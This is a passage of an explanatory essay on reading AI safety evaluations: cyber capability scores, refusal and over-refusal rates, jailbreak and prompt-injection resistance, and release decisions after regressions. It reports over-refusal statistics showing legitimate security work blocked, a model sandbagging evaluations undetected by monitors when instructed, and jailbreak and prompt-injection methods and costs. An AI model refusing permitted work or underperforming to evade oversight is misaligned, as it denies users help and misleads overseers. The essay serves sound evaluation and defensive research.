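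These failures don't refute the Critical rating, since OpenAI's experts had watched Astra succeed against hardened software. It is less clear whether Astra can attack "many" such systems, because the card describes only two successes. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating, since a rating that was too high would mostly cost money and inconvenience defenders, while one that was too low would leave a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

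Security test sets can change between cards too. OpenAI's July card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in the same Irregular benchmark, or about 10%. In September, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Comparing Astra's 38% with the July figure would suggest that the success rate had quadrupled, but on the same challenges it was about two and a half times as high.

### Why a skill score is a lower bound

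A success shows that the model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or with different tools or instructions. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure.

Even a small change in the setup can raise a score. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench with a limit of 300 turns, then again with an automatic message telling it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Its average rose from 11.80 points out of 16 to 12.61. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, on the same benchmark. Sol did better with 300 turns, but its lead narrowed with 600, so part of that lead came from working faster. In the o1 test, the model made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted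 their software to help it recover, but NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

The lower bound holds only if the successes are genuine. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks that its memory of published flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from its training, and used that to take control of the program. This shows skill with old flaws but is weaker evidence of skill with new ones. OpenAI therefore built another version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

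A grader's limitations can also cap a model's score. On SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript engines, OpenAI found that the public grader could not always trace a crash to its cause, so the company added a second agent to investigate. Improving the grader can raise a model's score even if the model's skill has not changed.

### Reasons for a low skill score

A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, but there are at least four other explanations.

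**Refusals and rerouting.** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable is for the public and has stricter safeguards. When its classifiers flag a request about hacking, most products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Fable therefore performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, and the company doesn't publish separate scores for Fable. Comparing Fable with Mythos on these tasks would measure the safeguards rather than the underlying skill. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same arrangement for the models' successors.

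The safeguards can also lower scores that seem unrelated to security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic's results show Fable 5.1 losing 5.1 points to cyber safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks that did not involve hacking. A programmer might see this as a decline in coding ability.

A lower score can reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the test setup didn't get the model to show what it can do. If the score rises with more time, better tools or clearer instructions, the original score understated the model's ability. The way a model presents its findings can also affect its score. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, even though its training was meant to improve its security skills. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter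 and less detailed.

**Deliberate underperformance.** A model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra did this when OpenAI told it to underperform in tests without being noticed, and it succeeded even against monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The result shows that Astra can sandbag when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but Astra's result suggests that monitoring could miss some cases. One warning sign would be a model that gets better at programming and at reading code but worse at finding flaws in it.

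A lower score can also mean that the developer deliberately limited the skill. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training, but the announcement doesn't say how well this worked. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of those efforts. Anthropic says it did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for hacking and that any such skill probably came from the model's general abilities. Not training a skill is a weaker limit than trying to reduce it, because the skill may still grow as the model improves.

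Testers can separate some of these explanations by running the same test on a version of the model without refusals or classifiers. If that version scores much higher, the safeguards caused the low score. If it also scores low, the model may be weak, held back or sandbagging, or the test may be poor.

### Helping with more malicious requests

OpenAI tests how its models respond to harmful cyber requests using prompts from real use and synthetic prompts, which it creates artificially. The safe-response rates for three successive models were:

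| Prompts | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real use | 0.964 | 0.928 | 0.981 |
| Synthetic | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.998 |

On prompts from real use, the share of unsafe responses doubled from 3.6% to 7.2% between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5. Results on synthetic prompts improved slightly, so a developer relying on them alone would have missed the regression.

In the September card, OpenAI instead scores each run from 0, for clearly disallowed behaviour, to 1, for safe behaviour, and averages the results over eight sources of chats and agent tasks. A score of 0.95 could mean that 5% of runs were clearly disallowed or that 10% were borderline and scored 0.5. A small drop in the average may also hide a large fall in one source, so it helps to look for results by source, especially for agent tasks, where the model may carry out an attack as well as explain it.

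System-level safeguards may catch some of the unsafe responses that the model produces. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6% of the risky cyber cases in a test the company made deliberately difficult. The monitor would therefore stop many unsafe responses but not all, and it may be weakest on the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

Whether a request is malicious often depends on who is making it. A company's security team and an attacker might use the same words to ask for help scanning the company's server for weaknesses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that users couldn't prove. This would help both defenders and attackers, so the same change could lower a model's score on a misuse test and raise it on an over-refusal test.

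### Refusing more legitimate security work

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. The company acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. "Potentially harmful" is a broad category, so the figure does not mean misuse fell tenfold. The card also doesn't include the number of legitimate requests the safeguards block.

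OpenAI later published better evidence of the effect on defenders. The GPT-6 Astra card compares how often models complete defensive tasks with and without Daybreak Blue, a form of access that relaxes the safeguards for approved security workers. The tasks include writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, and red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission.

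| Model and access | Proof-of-concept exploits | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 90% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | 92% | 76.9% |

Astra seems slightly worse than its predecessor at both tasks with standard access, but it is better at both with Daybreak Blue. The standard scores mostly measure what the safeguards allow. An ordinary user trying to prove that a flaw in their own software is exploitable will nearly always fail with either model, while an approved defender will usually succeed.

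Some refusals come from the model itself rather than the classifiers. Another test used advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system or linking several flaws into one attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the system-level safeguards made almost no difference because Sol itself refuses these requests. A defender therefore needs to know whether the model or the classifiers refused a request, since wider access would solve the problem for most proof-of-concept exploits, but these advanced requests need a different model.

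Whether 1.5% is a bad result depends on the user. OpenAI doesn't want the general public to get this kind of help, but a professional tester may need it every day. The security industry has long complained about refusal rates, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic decides what to block partly by the kind of material involved. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working from. This will also block some defenders who need to examine compiled programs, for example when a supplier won't share its source code.

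To measure unnecessary blocking, Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two older models and had a grader pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The sample may understate the problem because it would miss defenders who had stopped using the older models after repeated refusals.

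Sonnet 5's safeguards had a low rate of unnecessary blocking, but they also failed to catch some of the prohibited searches in compiled programs. Blocking less of everything would lower that rate too, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the safeguards still stop harmful requests.

### Writing less secure code

A model can also create security problems for people who never asked it about security. Someone might ask for a shopping website and get one that works but lets a visitor read other customers' orders. The user had no bad intentions, and the attacker who finds the flaw may not use AI. Neither refusal tests nor hacking tests would reveal this problem.

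In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues gave models 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of an application. They first tested whether each program worked, then attacked it with real exploits. On average, they could break into around half of the working programs each model wrote. OpenAI's o1, the best model for correctness, produced working programs 62% of the time. Models have become much better at programming since then, so these rates are out of date, but the method is still useful because it shows that a program can pass ordinary software tests and still be insecure.

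A security score depends on which programs the tester counts. Suppose an old model and a new model each write 100 programs. The old model produces 60 that work, of which 30 are secure, and the new model produces 80 that work, of which 36 are secure. Among working programs, the share with a security flaw rises from 50% to 55%, which looks like a regression, but the share of all programs that both work and are secure also rises, from 30% to 36%. A team that checks all its code will benefit from the extra secure programs, while a team that publishes anything that works will release 44 insecure programs instead of 30.

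The meaning of a "secure coding" score also depends on what the test measures. The "Secure and defensive coding" section of Anthropic's card reports how often safeguards block defensive programming work, not whether the code that Claude writes contains flaws. A model could do very well on that measure by never blocking a programmer and still write code that is easy to attack.

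## Testing resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

The score in a resistance test depends on the model, the quality of the attacks, and the number of attempts the attacker gets.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The test that takes the least effort uses a fixed set of attacks, which the tester prepares once and runs against every model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such test, adapted from an academic benchmark called StrongReject. OpenAI combined known jailbreaks with requests that its models should refuse, and checked the responses with its usual policy graders. Because the attacks stay the same, a fixed set works well for checking whether an old weakness has returned.

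However, a fixed set of attacks overstates the robustness of a model that has trained on similar ones, because the model may only have learned to recognise their wording or format. The prompt-injection tests in the 2025 card had this flaw, as did the later ones for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.2 got a near-perfect score on the 2025 tests, but OpenAI warned that such tests "overrepresent robustness" because it could only test attacks it knew about. Real attackers can look for attacks that OpenAI doesn't know about.

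One remedy is to hold out an attacker, meaning that the developer tests the model on attacks from a source it did not use in training. Another is to use adaptive attackers, which adjust their approach during a conversation based on the model's replies. These behave more like a determined person, but they cost more to run. They also make comparisons between models less exact, because each model faces different messages.

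### GPT-6 Astra's results

OpenAI's fixed set for GPT-6 Astra covers biology, violence and hacking. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half of those in each category came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers and reported these refusal rates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
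| Biology, high risk | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 11.5% (8.3–14.9) |
| Biology, severe | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 12.1% (8.8–15.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7% (92.5–96.8) | 21.6% (17.6–25.7) | 22.3% (18.1–26.5) |
| Violence, severe | 98.3% (96.9–99.5) | 48.3% (43.2–53.3) | 38.0% (33.1–43.0) |
| Hacking | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 57.0% (51.9–62.1) |

The selection effect described earlier exaggerates Astra's lead, and OpenAI says the older models' scores do not represent their performance in real use. Those models' low scores therefore don't mean that most jailbreaks succeed against them.

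Comparing Astra with the two smaller models in its own generation is fairer. GPT-6 Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biology prompts and GPT-6 Luna refused 73.0%, so Astra was still well ahead. Luna refused 87.5% of the hacking prompts, and its interval overlaps Astra's. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

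The table combines results for the familiar and held-out attackers, but it still sets a lower limit on Astra's refusal rate against the held-out one. Even if Astra refused every hacking prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused 83% of the held-out attacker's prompts to average 91.5%. Its resistance therefore extended to at least one attacker it had not trained against, although a person might try an attack that no attacker model has produced.

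OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers from its own red-teaming exercises, which were held out too and quite different from the ones used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models. OpenAI counted a model as successful at a given number of attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

### The attack budget

To hold out, a model has to block every attempt in the attack budget. If it blocks each one independently with probability p, its probability of surviving n attempts is

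survival = pⁿ

Small differences between high scores therefore matter a great deal. In OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection, the kind planted in outside material, the average share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. An increase of less than four points sounds minor, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18. The formula gives these chances of surviving every attempt:

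| Attempts | At 96.23% | At 99.79% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 81% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 12% |

An attacker would need about 18 attempts for a 50% chance of success at the lower resistance rate and about 330 at the higher one. Even then, an attacker who keeps trying will probably succeed eventually.

Prompt injection can also reach many users at once. If 10,000 agents each read a page containing an attack, and 0.21% of them follow its instructions, the attacker gains control of 21. At 3.77%, the attacker would control 377. The attacker may not care which users are affected, so a failure rate that seems negligible to any one user may still make the attack worthwhile.

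### Why attempts are not independent

Some attacks work much better than others, so repeated attempts do not behave like coin tosses. An average resistance rate of 99.79% could mean that every attack has a 0.21% chance of working, or that 21 attacks in 10,000 always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating an attack doesn't help, because it either works the first time or never does. A model would then resist 100 repetitions of one randomly chosen attack 99.79% of the time, compared with 81% in the first case.

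Attackers also learn from their failures. A refusal may reveal which part of a request triggered it, so the tenth attempt can be more likely to succeed than the first. In that case, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. Once an attack works, its author can publish it, and thousands of people can then succeed on their first attempt. Developers can interrupt this process by suspending accounts or fixing the weakness, but only if they notice the attack.

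Measuring attackers' success over several attempts is better than calculating it from a single average. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, did this for a version of Astra with safeguards on, using 1,810 prompt injections involving coding, other tools and control of a computer. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

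The 8.5% attack success rate after 15 attempts could come from a model with a 0.6% chance of failing on each attempt, or from one that always fails in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the others. Comparing results for different numbers of attempts helps distinguish the two. If attempts are independent, the success rate would be about 14 times as high after 15 attempts as after one. If the rate hardly rises, the model has a few persistent weaknesses, which the developer may be able to find and fix.

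### Why resistance is scored by category

An attacker who wants help with a particular crime will attack the model's defences against that crime, so an average across categories doesn't describe the risk from any real attacker. It can also hide a regression. Across the five rows of OpenAI's table, the average refusal rate rose from 28.2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 29.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rate for high-risk biology fell by half, from 11.5% to 5.8%, which is too large a drop to be due to chance. A higher refusal rate for severe violence offset this drop in the average.

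Astra's average is 96.0%, but its failure rate on hacking is 8.5%, about twice its average failure rate. OpenAI also rates Astra's hacking skill as Critical, so a successful jailbreak could do the most damage in the category where Astra fails most often.

A model's resistance to jailbreaks varies by subject because its training and safeguards do. Developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking, so a model may resist jailbreaks on those subjects but give way to the same techniques when the subject is fraud. In OpenAI's 2025 system card, GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on the StrongReject test. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the failures to grader errors and the rest to an apparent regression in its illicit activity category. Outside testers also report results by subject. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives separate scores for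 chemical and biological weapons.

### The cost of a jailbreak

A percentage doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. In July 2026, FAR.AI, an independent research nonprofit, tried to measure that effort as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most of the harmful requests in a subject area. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the tests, which covered the leading models of four developers.

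The researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and rewrote them because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate online. They combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. All the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model. The researchers sent them through the developers' public programming interfaces, where developers can add safeguards beyond those trained into the model.

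The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least four, they tried 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

To estimate the cost, they multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts an attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable. They also adjusted for near-duplicates. If ten successful attacks are variations on one idea, the model has fewer separate weaknesses than if they are ten different ideas, and an attacker will probably take longer to find one. The estimates were:

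| Area | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
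| Hacking | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

"Over $14,200" means the researchers found no universal jailbreak. The figure is a lower bound based on the rule of three, so it reflects how much they tested as well as how resistant the model is. It can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is more resistant than Grok 4.5 in biology.

Expert attacks were much more effective than random ones against the weaker models. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one area against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal in at least one area against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack in either set was universal in any area against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

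The biology result is less certain than it looks. Human labelling of 600 responses showed that the automated grader had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly across attacks, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses are probably uneven, because ten expert attacks passed the biology threshold against the older Grok 4.3. None passed against Grok 4.5, so its biology defences probably improved. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

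FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives lower costs, including $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for hacking alone. These come from a simpler method that divides the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found, counting every near-duplicate in full. Hacking is Grok's cheapest area by this method, but the most expensive of the four broken areas in the table. Both methods rank the models in the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than any single price.

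All the prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also left out adaptive attacks, which can succeed against strong models when static attacks stop making progress. The announcement therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

### Resistance scores and real-world risk

GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's fixed set, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any area. OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers and used prompts written to beat earlier models. FAR.AI tested the model as customers receive it and did not count attacks that worked on only some requests. The 5.8% figure greatly understates the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse a jailbreak in real use.

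There are other reasons not to treat these scores as measures of risk. Real attackers can lose their accounts, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers risky. The tests also change as models improve and attackers find new methods, so a score from one year may have no equivalent in the next.

A success rate also counts a jailbreak that produces a vague answer the same as one that produces a working cyberattack. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal resembles CVSS, the scoring system security teams use to rank software flaws.

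Testing a model without its classifiers can reveal weaknesses in the model that the classifiers would hide. If SecureBio had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only with its classifiers, it would not have noticed how rarely the early variant itself refused to help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI might then have released a model that relied almost entirely on its classifiers to block such requests.

Separate tests can't show how well the layers work together, though. Suppose a model resists 91.5% of attacks and a classifier, tested alone, catches 90%. If the two fail independently, 0.85% of attacks will get past both. If the classifier tends to miss the same attacks that succeed against the model, the share could be as high as 8.5%. Developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as each layer.

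OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in biology and hacking. Part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, and the company's attackers could often see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and added protections against them. Four outside companies could see which safeguard had blocked an attack, but they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Their result is good evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, but OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

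## Investigating a drop and deciding on release

When a category's score falls by more than chance would explain, the developer still has to find out whether the model really got worse, why, and whether users will notice. The developer can then retrain the model, restrict who may use it, release it with an extra safeguard, or hold it back.

### From a lower score to a cause

The easiest check is to read the failed responses, starting with those to prompts that the old model passed. For the May 2026 drop in the gore category, there were 21 to 38 of these, which one person could read in an afternoon. Some will be clear violations. Others may be acceptable responses that the grader misjudged, borderline cases that the policy doesn't settle, or signs of a broken test, such as a conversation that stops in the wrong place.

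To measure the grader's errors, people need to label both passes and failures from both models, without knowing which model wrote each response. Reviewers who read only the new model's failures can find responses wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as passes, so any correction will raise the model's score.

Rerunning only the failed prompts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model passes each of 500 prompts 95% of the time, so about 25 responses fail. If the tester reruns only those 25 prompts, about 24 will pass, and the score will rise from 95% to almost 99.8% although the model hasn't changed. A fair rerun includes every prompt and both models, and adding new prompts from the same category makes it more informative. A rerun can also catch setup mistakes, like the one that led OpenAI to correct GPT-6 Astra's health scores.

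If the drop remains after these checks, the developer can look for a cause in training, for example by testing the checkpoints saved along the way. With 16 checkpoints, starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range finds the first bad one in about four tests, as long as the score fell at one point and stayed down. The developer can then ask what changed at that point. If it was a batch of examples meant to make the model friendlier, training again without them will show whether the score recovers. Retraining is much more expensive than reading responses, and it may not give a clear answer when several changes each contributed a little.

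The remaining checks are to rerun the prompts with the system-level safeguards on, and to compare the old and new models in a live trial, where some users get the new model and others keep the old one. These checks show how much of the problem reaches users, but they can't show that the model itself is fine.

### Fixing the model or adding protection around it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* groups protections by how they work. Some limit the model's abilities and others change its behaviour through training. Developers can also detect and block misuse, control who gets access, or support defences outside the company. The report covers severe risks, but a developer has much the same options when results drop in a less severe category.

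OpenAI has often released a model and relied on protections around it. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant on gore (0.765, down from 0.827) and sexual content (0.914, down from 0.970). OpenAI released it with the same kinds of protection it had cited for GPT-5.5 Instant in May. For gore, those protections apply only to users OpenAI believes are under 18, so they did not offset the drop for adults. That choice is defensible if the company considers gory fiction a minor harm to adults.

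The drop in the sexual content score is more troubling because OpenAI had already fixed this problem once. On the August version of the test, the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.836, and an update later in May raised this to 0.989. Two releases later, GPT-5.6 Sol had lost about half of the gain. Developers can reduce the risk of a fixed problem returning by keeping old failures as a permanent test. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, checking that those found in earlier rounds of testing don't work on GPT-6 Astra.

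### The October 2026 regressions

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT. The card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), reports significant regressions on tests for users under 18:

| Test and model | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | Extra failures per 100 responses | Extra failures as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 15.1 | 66% |
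| Emotional reliance, Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 19.3 | 73% |
| Sexual content, Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 8.0 | 83% |

Sol's failures on emotional reliance almost tripled, and Luna's more than tripled. Luna's failures on sexual content rose to six times their previous rate.

OpenAI gave two explanations. It said that the grader had overreacted to nicknames such as "bro", and that the results didn't include the effect of a classifier for teenagers.

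Nicknames could plausibly have affected the grades, because other researchers have found that irrelevant features of style can sway safety graders, but the effect would have to be large. If GPT-6 Sol was as safe as its predecessor, the grader must have wrongly failed about 15 of every 100 responses, or two-thirds of everything it failed. For Luna, the figure is 19 in 100. For nicknames to explain these errors, at least that many responses must have contained one. If the grader wrongly failed only half of the responses with nicknames, the models must have used them in 30% to 40% of their responses.

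The developer can test this by deleting the nicknames from the failed responses and grading them again, to see whether Sol's score returns to about 0.92. It can also add "bro" to responses from GPT-5.6 that passed and see how many now fail. Human reviewers can then label a sample of the disputed responses.

The reviewers would need a clear policy, because a nickname can be relevant to this category. OpenAI designed the original test of emotional reliance to detect unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it, and it trains its models not to present themselves to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. "Nice work, bro" after a maths problem is harmless, but "You don't need them, bro, you've got me" is a violation even without the nickname. A change that made the models chummier could have caused both false alarms and real failures, so finding some grader errors wouldn't rule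 out real failures.

Nicknames also don't explain Luna's drop in sexual content, so OpenAI would need a separate explanation for that. A weakness in how the new models treat teenagers could explain both drops.

Emotional reliance scores have also fallen in other OpenAI releases, though on different tests. In *GPT-Live*, OpenAI's card for voice models, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 for the larger model, and in August's simulated conversations with adults it fell from 0.989 to 0.961. But GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six of September's under-18 categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for teenagers on. If those protections included the classifier that was missing in October, Astra's results are little help in judging how GPT-6 Sol should have scored without it.

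Leaving out the classifier could have caused the drop only if it was on when OpenAI tested the older models. The classifier could still stop many of the extra failures from reaching teenagers. To bring the failure rate back to that of the older models without a classifier, it would have to catch 66% of Sol's failures and 73% of Luna's on emotional reliance, and 83% of Luna's on sexual content. Even then, teenagers might be worse off than before if the same classifier had been protecting them from the older models' failures. It can also only help users whom OpenAI recognises as teenagers. A 15-year-old whom OpenAI takes for an adult would get neither the classifier nor the stricter behaviour that OpenAI trains its models to adopt with younger users.

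Without scores that include the classifier, the most reasonable conclusion is that Luna got worse on sexual content, at least some of the drop in the emotional reliance score is probably real, and the effect on teenagers is unknown. The day after the release, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*), though the group must have done most of its testing on earlier models.

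OpenAI had reason to release the models, since holding them back would also have delayed their safety improvements. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍's Chinese news report on the card, lists several of these. Both models resisted long, adaptive jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested, and GPT-6 Sol's score for refusing severe biological requests rose from 0.954 to 0.980.

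But OpenAI already estimates which users are under 18, so it could have kept them on GPT-5.6 until it had fixed the problem or shown that the grader was wrong. That would have meant running two sets of models for a while and making teenagers wait for the improvements. For Luna it still seems the better choice, because Luna had the larger regressions and serves the free plan, which many teenagers probably use. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers on 30 October, about three weeks after the release.

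### SecureBio's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra

On 30 October 2026, four days after getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the outside tester SecureBio told OpenAI about the early variant that refused only 2.1% of the DNA-screening requests with its classifiers off. Earlier checkpoints had refused them all, so the drop was clear without a statistical test. OpenAI fixed the problem in an updated variant, which refused every request and arrived on 6 November, 11 days before the release.

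The skill tests gave much less cause for concern. SecureBio compared the model with GPT-6 Astra on several of them:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Practical virology | About three points higher, at about 61% |
| Human pathogens | Modestly higher |
| Molecular biology | Lower |
| Highly specialised biology | Lower |
| Evading DNA-synthesis screening | Slightly lower, at 69.8% instead of 72.8% |

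The variant without biological safeguards also did well at rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and sometimes exceeded the published results. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and didn't amount to a distinct jump in biological skill. A developer that saw only these results could have assumed that the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra would be enough for its successor, and missed that one of the layers of protection had almost disappeared.

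OpenAI took a week to supply the fix, and SecureBio says all the variants share the same underlying checkpoint, so the fix probably didn't require a large new training run. A quick fix needs careful checking. The updated variant refused 100% of requests on the test that had revealed the problem, but OpenAI could have achieved this either by restoring the model's general caution about dangerous biology or by teaching it to refuse this kind of request. To tell these apart, a tester needs other kinds of dangerous requests, preferably ones the developer hasn't seen.

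The tester also needs harmless requests, because a model could pass by refusing anything that mentions DNA. One of SecureBio's tests, BioTIER, measures whether a model refuses hazardous biology questions and whether it answers benign ones.

Early access for outside testers gave OpenAI some time to act on the problem SecureBio found. If SecureBio had raised it only in its final report on 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it and repeat the tests, or would have had to postpone the release. The drawback of early access is that outside testers may test a version that never reaches the public.

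### Moving the refusal boundary

OpenAI's own tests of the same models found another regression. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

A refusal boundary is the point at which a request seems dangerous enough for the model to decline it. Suppose each request has an apparent risk from 0 to 10 and the model refuses anything rated 7 or higher. An undisguised request for help with a biological weapon might rate 9. A jailbreak that presents the request as a vaccine project might lower the rating to 6, so the model helps. If the developer moves the boundary from 7 to 5, the model will refuse the disguised request, but it will also refuse a real vaccine researcher whose question rates 6.

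Moving the boundary doesn't make the model better at recognising the disguise, so a stronger jailbreak that brought the rating down to 4 would still work. But it can be much faster than teaching the model to see through new disguises. Developers can also vary the boundary between users, as OpenAI does for accounts it considers risky, so that most researchers don't face the stricter one.

A higher jailbreak score after such a change could come entirely from extra caution, so it should appear beside the refusal rate for legitimate requests on the same subjects. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the regression plainly and says the adjustment partly mitigated it. The regression may have had the same cause as SecureBio's finding, since in both cases models of the same generation were less likely to refuse high-risk requests.

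### When a live trial disagrees with a test

OpenAI had conflicting evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's regression on self-harm. In August's simulated conversations, the model scored 0.901, down from 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which means the share of messages breaking the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. But live trials showed no increase, and OpenAI released the model.

Live trials involve real people, so they are better evidence about ordinary use. The simulated users were adversarial, and OpenAI had built the tests around its models' past failures, so the simulation may have overrepresented a kind of conversation that hardly ever happens. System-level safeguards, which OpenAI's behaviour tests normally leave out, may also have stopped some of the bad responses in the live trial.

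How reassuring the live trial is depends on its size, which OpenAI doesn't give. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates of bad responses from the old and new models. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small rates at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

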